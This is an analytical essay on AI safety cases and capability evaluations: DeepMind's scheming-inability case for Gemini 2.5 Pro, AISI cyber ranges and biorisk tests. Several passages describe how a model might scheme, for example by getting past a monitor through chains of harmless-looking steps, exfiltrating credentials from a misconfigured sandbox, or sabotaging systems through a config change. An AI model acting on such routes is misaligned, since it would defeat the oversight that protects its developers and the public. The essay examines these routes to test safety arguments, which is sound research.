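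DeepMind might not accept the $1 billion threshold. The reviewers quote another DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), which describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold open. The CrowdStrike example, a day of crashed computers, may not meet that description. But to dismiss it, DeepMind would have to state a threshold, which the safety case does not do.

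### What the literature says about awareness

The expert consensus that DeepMind cites for the awareness requirement consists of two sources, both of which the reviewers read. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. The reviewers judged that this supports the view that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but does not establish how much it needs or how to measure it.

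In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), Richard Ngo and colleagues also connect awareness with deception. But they discuss failures that need no awareness, such as a model that exploits a flaw in its reward signal, or one that learns the wrong goal and pursues it competently. DeepMind cited the connection with deception but left out these other failures.

DeepMind cites three more sources to show that experts disagree about the level and type of awareness required. Two mainly measure awareness in existing models and find that it appears to grow with model size. The third connects a model's self-knowledge with its ability to act on that knowledge. None gives a level below which a model is safe. The reviewers conclude that awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but this does not make "basic" awareness the right minimum.

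DeepMind has to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has less awareness than the minimum a schemer would need. Without an agreed minimum, a poor result on awareness tests shows only that the model has less awareness than the tests demand.

### When the deployment supplies what the model lacks

The reviewers also developed their own scenarios for how a model inside Google could cause severe harm. In one, a safety researcher testing a model in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, mistakenly gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model finds passwords and sensitive code, sends them outside the company, and sets up a foothold there. This requires hacking skill and the ability to plan over a long period. The reviewers rate stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary, because the researcher's mistake had already removed the barriers those abilities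 would have overcome.

The reviewers describe a similar effect without any such mistake. Instructions, stored notes and the results of earlier tasks can gradually reveal to a model where it is running and what surrounds it. The software that manages its work can also let it carry out a series of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file and then changing a setting, that together do something a monitor would have blocked. The deployment can thus supply some of the awareness and stealth that the model would otherwise need itself. The reviewers therefore think DeepMind set its thresholds too high, at least for the deployed agent as opposed to the bare model.

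These scenarios came from group brainstorming, and the plausibility ratings are the reviewers' own judgements. The reviewers rated the sandbox scenario moderately plausible without extra safeguards. That is enough to show that a route to harm is missing from DeepMind's argument, but it gives little idea of how likely that route is.

### From "lacks one" to "lacks both"

The reviewers reject the premise that a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no awareness could still do so if its instructions told it what it needed to know. A model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with the help of people who agreed with it. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show the model lacks both.

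If either ability can be enough, DeepMind's first premise changes from H → (S ∧ A), in the notation used earlier, to H → (S ∨ A). The conclusion ¬H then follows only if the model has neither ability (¬S ∧ ¬A).

The reviewers' version of the second premise is much harder to establish than DeepMind's. If the model has an invented 20% chance of having each ability, and the two chances are independent, DeepMind's version has a 4% chance of being false, because the model would need both abilities. The reviewers' version is false if the model has at least one of them, which has a probability of 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%. If one cause, such as poor elicitation, would have hidden both abilities together, the probability is 20% for either version.

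DeepMind could reply that, by its definition, a model that reads the facts about its situation in its instructions and acts on them arguably has situational awareness. The example would then not contradict the first premise. It would still undermine the argument by casting doubt on the second premise, because a test that left out those instructions would have understated the model's awareness.

Changing the wording to "lacks both" would not be enough to support the headline claim either, because in the sandbox scenario a model could lack both abilities and still do severe harm.

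### What an accident proves about scheming

The reviewers point out that DeepMind's headline claim does not mention scheming, so, read literally, it covers harm from misuse, from a model that has learned the wrong goal without hiding it, and from many copies of a model failing in the same way at once. DeepMind's tests address none of these. The claim also refers to a "model X" and a "deployment Y", while the evidence concerns particular models in a loosely described internal setting.

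The CrowdStrike outage is a rebutting defeater for the broad wording of DeepMind's supporting claim, because people under ordinary oversight caused harm above the reviewers' threshold. An AI coding agent could make the same kind of mistake. In another of the reviewers' scenarios, an agent changes the settings of a Google Cloud service, a human reviewer approves the change without noticing the danger, and a cascading failure takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals.

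DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim, that people under ordinary oversight cannot deliberately cause severe harm while concealing what they are doing, unless they are exceptionally skilled. The CrowdStrike accident does not contradict this, because nobody there was concealing anything.

The CrowdStrike accident is still relevant to how much skill a saboteur would need, because the company's controls failed to stop a destructive change that nobody had disguised. A saboteur who submitted the same file would have needed little skill beyond appearing careless. In DeepMind's defence, accidents slip through from among a very large number of changes, while a saboteur needs one particular change to succeed. Investigators also found the cause of the crash, so a model that tried this would probably get only one attempt. But one attempt may be enough if a single update can cost billions of dollars.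 The accident is therefore an undercutting defeater for the narrower claim. The claim may still be true, but the level of stealth it says a saboteur needs is unsupported.

The reviewers briefly mention a better example. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden from his managers. Kerviel acted deliberately and covertly under ordinary oversight, so his case directly tests the narrower claim. The reviewers say it did not involve top human-level covert behaviour. DeepMind could answer that anyone who deceived a large bank on that scale must have been exceptionally skilled. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because DeepMind has not defined "top human-level stealth".

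The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either narrow the headline claim to name scheming and the setting in which the model will work, or add arguments for the other kinds of harm. Narrowing is easier and would make the claim consistent with most of the paper's text. A company deciding whether to deploy the model would then need separate arguments for everything the narrower claim left out. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not cover harm from mistakes or from a person misusing a misaligned model.

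## Does failing the test tasks mean failing at the real task?

Even with a complete list of threat models, a developer still has to show that a poor score on 40 puzzles means the AI could not attack a real water plant. That inference holds only if the puzzles and test conditions represent a real attack.

Goemans and colleagues require performance on a proxy task to correlate with performance in the real activity. A developer can argue that it does because the task resembles the steps an attacker has to take, or because it predicts success at those steps for some other reason. The developer can support this claim with experiments on people, expert judgement, or prediction evals, which measure how accurately someone can use one set of results to forecast a model's performance under different conditions.

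### What the side-claim has to guarantee

If any model capable of carrying out or assisting the real activity would also pass the proxy task, a developer can conclude from a model's failure on the proxy that it lacks that capability. A correlation between proxy performance and real capability is not quite enough. A critic who argues from a high score that the model is dangerous needs the converse, that any model that passes the proxy could carry out or assist the real activity.

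A test can satisfy one of these conditions without the other. Anyone who can translate a French novel can read a French menu, so a person who cannot read the menu cannot translate the novel. Being able to read the menu, though, is very little evidence that a person can translate the novel. If the test is translating a sonnet and the real job is translating a parts catalogue, a person could fail the test and still do the job well.

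Luca Righetti (2024) gives a practical version of this in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, which examines OpenAI's tests of whether its o1-preview model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. He thinks such tests support a claim of inability if they are clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails them.

It is often hard to tell whether the test tasks or the real task is easier. The puzzles in the water-plant example are easier than a real attack in one way, because nobody defends the practice computers, but harder in another, because the model has to solve them alone. A real attacker could read the plant's manuals, ask a colleague, or take over when the model gets stuck.

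Barnett and Thiergart point out a related limit on what a score can predict. If a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can expect it to correctly answer about 60% of further questions of the same kind. But attackers do not draw their tasks from that set, and they can try approaches the testers never thought of.

### Picking the tasks and adding up the scores

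One doubt that Goemans and colleagues raise about proxy tasks is that evaluators may have an incentive, such as commercial pressure to release the model, to choose tasks it does badly on. Suppose testers give a model 100 puzzles and it solves 45. If they keep only 40 of the puzzles, including 9 that it solved, the reported score is 22.5%, half its score on the full set. The testers may not have meant to mislead anyone, and may have dropped many of the puzzles the model solved because they thought these were too easy to be informative.

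The suggested remedy is for outsiders to validate the selection, or for the developer to follow an external task standard. But an outsider who saw only the final 40 puzzles could not detect the problem, so the developer would also have to disclose the 60 it discarded, or settle the list before the model attempted any of them.

The other doubt is about interaction effects. Because skills combine, a total score may not reflect the full range of a model's real-world ability. The invented model's 9 correct answers might be spread evenly across all types of puzzle, or they might include every puzzle about the remote-access software that the water plant uses. The score would be 9 out of 40 either way, but only in the second case would the model be a threat to the plant. Righetti makes the same point about OpenAI's biology tests, where an average of about 66% could include 90% on one pathogen and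 40% on another.

A model's skills can also combine with a person's. On one set of long biology questions, according to figures Righetti collected from several OpenAI documents, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself. Righetti warns that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it did not, the model's own score was almost useless for predicting how much it could help a novice.

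Barnett and Thiergart describe another way a total score can mislead. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material it reads while working, which is called in-context learning. It might then complete the whole task despite its low component scores.

External validation does little to address interaction effects, since a reviewer could approve each puzzle and still not know how the skills combine. Testers can learn more by setting a task that requires all the skills together.

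### From single puzzles to whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both kinds of test. Its capture-the-flag puzzles test specific skills in isolation. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, with each step depending on the one before.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a range that involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network and that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

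A model can do well on puzzles and still rarely finish a range, partly because it has to complete many steps in a row. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step, and any failure ended the attack, it would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time (0.9³²). To finish 3 attempts in 10, it would need a success rate of about 96% on each step. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step, which improves its odds, but success on separate puzzles still overstates its ability to complete an attack alone.

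An error in that direction need not undermine an inability argument. A model that cannot do the steps separately is unlikely to do them in sequence, so for fully automated attacks, any dangerous model would plausibly pass the puzzles.

For an attacker who does the planning and asks the model for help only at the difficult points, the puzzles are closer to real use than the range, which requires more of the model than this attacker needs. Claude Opus 4.6 had never finished The Last Ones, but it completed half the attack on average. A developer who reported only that the model had failed the range would leave out how much it could help someone able to do the rest.

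AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is the nearest real equivalent to the water plant. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the test gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment. Long tests are especially prone to this kind of undercutting defeater, because failure at an early step prevents testers from observing the later ones.

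In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The May results do not prove that the earlier checkpoint had the necessary skill, since the two checkpoints differed. But a developer who had cited the April failure in a safety case would have had to withdraw it within weeks, even though no new model had been announced.

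Both ranges are easier than many real targets. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders or defensive tools, and incurs no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI still listed these omissions in July 2026. It says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, so success on a range is weak evidence of danger to a well-run company.

The missing defences matter less to an inability argument, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network will presumably fail against a defended one. But the strongest models can now take over the undefended test networks. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and some models may fail on those. Such a failure would support a claim of inability only for threat models with well-defended targets, because the same model may still be able to break into a small firm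 that has none of those protections.

The isolated puzzles no longer distinguish between the strongest models either. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Each of these puzzles would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI adds that the puzzles cover only some of the skills that matter in real attacks.

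The choice of proxy also changes how far behind a weaker model appears to be. In July AISI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) reports that the open models trailed by about seven months on the ranges, a wider gap than on the isolated tasks. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. The range results also don't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or loses its way in a long attack. This matters to a developer about to publish a model's weights, because an attacker could supply the planning.

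### How much DeepMind's sixteen tasks weigh

AISI checked its short tests against longer ones. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had no larger test to connect its sixteen small tasks to its broad claim about what the model could do inside the company, so the outside reviewers had to rely on reasoning to judge how well the tasks supported the claim.

Two of the reviewers did this work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes their method, which comes from confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports a hypothesis. For each claim, they asked whether the test result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the answer as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation. They gave no numerical estimates in their main findings because the probabilities would have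 been highly subjective and the tasks overlapped.

The same result can support a narrow claim better than a broad one. Suppose that a model fails the awareness tasks and, using invented numbers, that it would fail 95% of the time if it lacked the specific behaviour they measure and 30% of the time if it had that behaviour. On the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure introduced earlier, the failure has a weight of (0.95 − 0.30) / (0.95 + 0.30), or 0.52, in favour of the narrow claim that the model lacks this behaviour.

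The broad claim is that the model has no awareness of its situation. A model with such awareness might still fail the tasks 70% of the time because it gives up too early, uses the tools badly, or shows its awareness only in other circumstances. The weight is then (0.95 − 0.70) / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.15.

The reviewers found much the same pattern in DeepMind's evidence:

| Step of the argument | Stealth | Situational awareness |
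|---|---|---|
| The tasks capture the ability in question | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The awareness tasks were the narrower set. Nine of the eleven were versions of the configuration-file task described earlier, and the other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's eleven tasks amounted to about three distinct tests.

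Combining the results as though they were independent can greatly overstate the evidence that a model lacks awareness. Suppose a model that lacks awareness is 1.5 times as likely to fail each task as a model that has it. Nine failures would be 1.5⁹, or about 38, times as likely if the tasks were independent, but only close to 1.5 times as likely if the tasks all amount to the same question. Repeating a question helps show that a failure was not bad luck, but it cannot show that the question was the right one to ask.

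The reviewers found no argument that the tasks tested every part of DeepMind's definition of situational awareness. The tasks also mostly ran in a single session on a Linux computer, so they would miss awareness that builds up over time. Because the tasks measured only what the model did, a model may fail them even if it notices that a setting is holding it back, because it lacks the persistence or technical skill to do anything about it.

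The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tasks, covering tracks and evading a monitoring system, provided substantial evidence of inability. A model with top human-level stealth should have done much better on them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A third task, which required a long-term strategy, provided weaker evidence because a model could fail it through poor planning alone.

The reviewers regarded the remaining two stealth tasks as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the reviewers thought the task tested persuasion more than stealth.

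DeepMind acknowledged that its tasks might be too difficult or too specific, and that the stealth results might not generalise to sabotage of code or research. Both possibilities cast doubt on the inability argument's condition that a dangerous model would pass the tests. An employee who would do badly in a staged deception exercise might still know where to insert a damaging change in familiar code, and the same could be true of a model.

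The reviewers suggest that DeepMind add tasks that require memory and work over several sessions, and test the whole deployed agent instead of mainly the bare model. DeepMind could also narrow the claim to the behaviour it measured, but the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably change configuration files is much weaker than the claim that it could not cause severe harm.

A small team made these judgements, and other reviewers might grade the same evidence differently. The two people who did the work said that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. Their count of nine similar tasks out of eleven is the most reliable part, because anyone can check it against DeepMind's published tests.

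### Written tests of biological risk

Biology has a better check, because researchers have compared written tests with physical work, but most of the evidence developers have published still comes from written tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' tests. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. On most of the published question sets, models had already overtaken human experts.

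Ho and Berg think a poor score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work. In the notation above, they accept R → P but doubt P → R.

Some of the questions they describe also cast doubt on the first condition. In one set, ProtocolQA, models must find artificial errors that were added to published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg note that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. A model that misses planted errors might still guide someone well through a correct procedure.

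Ho and Berg also could not judge most of the unpublished tests, because developers gave too little detail about the tests' contents or scoring. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description might help an attacker, but that does not explain why a company would leave out, for example, the range of possible scores. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk.

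Sceptics of the danger object that making a biological weapon takes hands-on skill and access to expensive facilities, neither of which a written test measures. Ho and Berg accept that developers had not answered this objection, but think the objection may overstate the importance of manual skill, which expert virologists do not single out as the main obstacle. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make such weapons, but that developers cannot rule this out.

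OpenAI's decision to release o1-preview illustrates the problem. In 2024 the company said that the model could not meaningfully help novices create a CBRN threat, because creating one "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI released the model before completing a laboratory test it was developing, and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. For each test, Righetti asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice create such a threat, and whether the model had clearly failed it.

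| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding faults in procedures | Probably | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Unpublished test of specialists' unwritten knowledge | Uncertain, as OpenAI gave no sample questions | 69%, from a near-final version | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning multi-step experiments | No | 39%, from a near-final version | 60% |

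None of the three tests meets both conditions. ProtocolQA may be easy enough for a failure to be reassuring, but o1-preview did about as well as the experts. On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview fell well short of the experts, but the test is meant to show whether models can assist professional biologists with new research, and a model could fail at that and still help a beginner. Righetti says he cannot tell from these tests whether o1-preview was dangerous, and he doubts that OpenAI could.

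Two written tests of the same skill can also show different gaps between the same models. The creator of BioLP-bench, another test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, commented on Righetti's post that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored similarly on ProtocolQA (48% and 53%). On BioLP-bench, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude (17% and 7.1%). Both tests ranked the models in the same order, and OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 strictly depends only on that order. But a developer who relied on the size of the gap would get a different safety margin from each test.

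As the written tests become too easy for models, developers and researchers replace them with harder ones. The harder tests are still useful for tracking progress, but a developer can always make the questions difficult enough for its model to fail. Failing them is therefore weaker evidence of inability, unless the tests remain easier than the real task.

### The laboratory trial

Ho and Berg thought that answering the sceptics would probably take physical experiments in which novices do the work with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial to date. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors.

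The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory on five tasks modelled on steps in making a virus. The staff who marked the results did not know which group each participant was in.

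Hong and colleagues preregistered completing the three core tasks as their main endpoint. Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and in the full group there was no significant difference on any individual task either.

Participants who had the models did better on four of the five tasks, although chance could account for the differences. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be nothing, or more than a doubling.

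The main endpoint is weak evidence of inability because so few people in either group reached it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Treating 5.2% against 6.6% as proof that models do not help novices would be the same mistake as treating a single failed puzzle as proof that a model cannot hack. The pooled estimate is more useful because it makes a very large effect unlikely, though Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were.

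The models in the trial did very well on written biology tests, some of them better than experts, so the written tests appear to have overstated how much they would help beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- Experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or recognise a wrong answer.
- Participants may not have got the best out of the models. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

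Participants' opinions fit the first explanation. Participants with access to models came to see them as less useful between the second and eighth weeks, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

A laboratory trial is a proxy for what a malicious person might do, and Ho and Berg had predicted that such trials could err in either direction. Hong and colleagues made success easier than it would be in reality by supplying the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and by simplifying some of the tasks. But real attackers might have more than eight weeks, greater determination and more practice at using models, so the trial could also understate the danger.

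Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, and biology-specific systems released since then make fewer errors on some of the work that the participants' models often got wrong. The trial also tested only novices. A trained biologist can more easily spot a model's mistakes and act on its good advice, so a small effect on beginners is little evidence about how much the same model would help an expert.

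## How the pass marks were set

Even if the 40 puzzles in the water-plant example closely resemble a real attack, the model's score of 9 means little until the developer decides which scores would be dangerous. The threshold should be the lowest score at which a model would give an attacker real help.

### The same score under different thresholds

In the example, novices with a search engine solved 5 puzzles on average, trainee security staff solved 18, and the developer set the threshold at 18. That threshold compares the model working alone with a trainee working alone, but the threat is a novice working with the model. If the 9 puzzles the model solved include none of the novice's 5, the two could solve 14 between them. To keep the pair below 18 in that case, the model would have to score below 18 − 5 = 13 on its own. Even that threshold assumes that the pair cannot solve any puzzle that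 neither can solve alone.

The average is also a doubtful threshold, because many trainees score below it. If one working trainee in ten solved no more than 8 puzzles but could still break into a small plant, dangerous scores would begin at about 8.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Verdict on a score of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The average trainee solves 18 | Safe |
| 13 | A novice could add 5 puzzles to the model's own | Safe |
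| 8 | The weakest tenth of trainees solve 8 or fewer | Unsafe |
| 5 | A model that beats the average novice may have something to teach one | Unsafe |

A reviewer can therefore accept the test result and still undercut the argument by pointing out that the developer had no good reason to choose 18 over 8.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to good practice in testing AI models, advises evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing a test rather than debate them while running it. A developer who set the threshold only after seeing the result of 9 could plausibly justify either of the first two rows.

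### Taking the threshold from human scores

Goemans and colleagues would base the thresholds in their cyber template on experiments with people. Evaluators would give the puzzles to technical non-experts and to cybersecurity apprentices, who could search the internet but not use the AI model. They would use each group's scores to judge roughly at what score a model begins to offer practical help with a real attack. Experts could also estimate how well each kind of attacker would do.

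*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way of comparing AI systems with people, recommends setting a human baseline by having many people attempt the tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. It also recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would suit a general comparison but not a safety threshold, because most adults would probably solve almost none of the hacking puzzles, and the developer needs to know how the people in the threat model would do.

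Those people are hard to recruit. Goemans and colleagues concede that participants in a study may not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers, and that an inability argument loses credibility without reliable data on uplift. They give this as a reason for more research and do not say which way the error would run. It could run either way:

- A paid trainee who gives up after an hour will score lower than a determined criminal with the same skills. If the developer uses the trainee's score as the threshold, the threshold will be too low, which is the cautious mistake.
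- A bored novice who gives up on the model after an hour will make the model look less useful than it would be to someone who persisted for a month. In an uplift experiment, this is the dangerous mistake.
- A trainee in a study works undisturbed, without fear of arrest, on a puzzle that certainly has a solution. These comforts raise the trainee's score, and with it the threshold.

A developer who reports only the average scores gives reviewers no way to judge which of these effects was largest.

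### DeepMind's human baselines and pass rate

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the stealth tasks with those of people. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind acknowledged that its human baselines were very few and noisy. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to add an argument that both sets of results were robust enough to compare.

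A small sample leaves a wide range of possible baselines. If 2 of 4 people complete a stealth task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate among people like them runs from about 7% to 93%. A model that succeeds 30% of the time could be much worse or much better than such people.

The noise matters less when a model does clearly worse than ordinary people, because DeepMind's claim is about top human-level stealth and such a model is also worse than the best people, at least on those tasks. It is harder to draw a conclusion when the model does about as well as the participants, since the scores of four ordinary people provide almost no information about how far the best would outscore them.

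The reviewers object that DeepMind set its minimum pass rate for situational awareness arbitrarily, and they suggest that the rate may be too low. In an inability argument, a rate that is too low would normally be the more cautious error, because it would class more models as aware. Without a reason for the rate, reviewers cannot rule out that it is too low or too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of the 11 awareness challenges (18%), but that figure alone does not show that the model is safe.

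Better baselines would not fully fix the stealth threshold, because it also depends on the disputed comparison between AI agents and employees. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind either lower the threshold or make a stronger case that its oversight of AI agents would work.

### Biology thresholds for Claude Opus 5

Developers usually publish their thresholds in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, contains two kinds of threshold. Some describe a dangerous capability in words, and others are scores on particular tests, which Anthropic calls benchmarks of notable capability.

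The first capability threshold, CB-1, concerns known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic does not attach a number to "significantly". The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic compares the model's test scores with the following thresholds:

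| Test | Threshold | Basis for it | Opus 5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | None stated in the card | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | 0.221 | The average score of experts | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade suppliers' screening (CB-1) | Success with all 10 pathogens by at least one method, for low concern | None stated in the card | 7 of 10 |
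| Modelling and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | The 75th percentile of human participants | Scores of 57 people | Above the threshold |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble (CB-2) | The score of an existing protein model, used simply | Shows whether the AI's own knowledge beats a specialised tool | Above the threshold |

For the virology tasks, the card refers readers to earlier system cards for test details but gives no reason for choosing 0.80. The choice mattered because Opus 5 passed that threshold on one of the two tasks by only 0.002. The threshold for the virology questions has an obvious meaning, but it no longer separates one model from another, because all four Anthropic models in the comparison scored at least twice the experts' average.

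A model could succeed with nine of the ten pathogens and still fall below the low-concern threshold for screening, even though an attacker needs only one. Anthropic also says it is not confident that differences on the screening test reflect differences in real attempts.

The RNA test has the best human baseline. Its 57 participants had two to three hours, the model had two hours of computing time, and graders used the same rubric for both. The participants came from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic calls them candidates. If they took the test while applying for jobs, they had good reason to try hard, which partly answers the objection about motives. Anthropic also kept the original measures for this threshold, even though it had found newer ones that distinguished recent models better.

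Even so, Anthropic does not explain in the card why the 75th percentile is the right level, and about 14 of the 57 people scored above it. Its higher threshold is the best participant's score, which depends on how many people took the test. On average, the best of n people drawn at random falls at about the n/(n + 1) point of the population, which is the 98th percentile for 57 people and the 91st for 10. Recruiting more participants would therefore tend to raise the threshold even if the danger stayed the same.

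Anthropic describes success on both CB-2 tests as a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel biological sequences or predict how they will behave. If that is correct, a score below the threshold is good evidence that a model lacks this ability, but a score above it is little evidence that the model has it. Opus 5 scored above both thresholds, and Anthropic relied on other evidence when it judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

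The capability threshold also differs between Anthropic's documents. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, published in February, a model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Under the July system card, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading specialists. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace its leading specialist would meet only the February threshold.

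### The twofold speed-up of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it refers to the company's own rate of progress. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In its February policy, Anthropic says it focuses on AI research because the field suits the strengths of current systems, is easier to assess than fields such as energy or weapons development, and could speed up all the other dangers. The policy gives no comparable argument for the factor of two. Anthropic calls it a working definition and says that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are lower or easier to measure.

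Anthropic later clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, not of researchers' productivity. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rate of progress rises with the square root of researchers' output because computing power is limited. Doubling researchers' output would then make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and reaching the threshold would require quadrupling their output.

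The system card gives two reasons for concluding that Opus 5 is below this threshold. Anthropic had not observed a sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, and the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The first reason is weak evidence about a new model, because a sustained acceleration takes time to appear and Anthropic published the card on the day of release. The second applies to Opus 5 directly but is a judgement.

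A threshold of two also allows large speedups. A company whose models made progress 1.9 times as fast would gain 3.8 years of progress in two years without crossing it.

### An earlier model as the threshold

Some developers compare a new model with an earlier one that they have already judged. In 2025, OpenAI used o3 to interpret the results for gpt-oss. Anthropic similarly argued that Opus 5's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Claude Mythos 5, a model it considers stronger in this area.

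When the pass mark is set by comparison with an earlier model, both models can take the same tests under similar conditions, without recruiting human participants. But the threshold is then justified by whatever evidence supported the verdict on the earlier model.

The comparison can also reduce how much new evidence is gathered. Because Anthropic did not expect Opus 5 to go beyond Mythos 5, it ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, and left out expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour) and uplift trials. It reasoned that this work is unlikely to change its assessment of a model that is not at the frontier. That is sensible if the automated tests rank the two models correctly, but the omitted work would have been a way to check that ranking.

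### Setting the threshold low

The usual reply to doubts about thresholds is to add a safety margin, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. Goemans and colleagues propose "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" to account for attackers who keep better techniques secret and states with better training data than the evaluators. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies the same idea by allowing the company to deploy a model whose capabilities are "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

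How far is sufficient depends on how much the model's performance could improve. If D is the lowest dangerous score and g is the largest factor by which later work could multiply the model's score, the threshold T should be no higher than

T = D / g.

In the water-plant example, danger begins at a score (D) of 18, and the model scores 9. If later tools and training could raise the model's score by half, the pass mark (T) is 12 and the model passes. If they could double it, T is 9 and the model is on the line. If they could triple it, T is 6 and the model fails. To set a pass mark with a margin, the developer therefore needs both D and g, the factor by which the score could later rise. Nobody can measure g on release day, because it includes the effect of techniques that do not exist yet.

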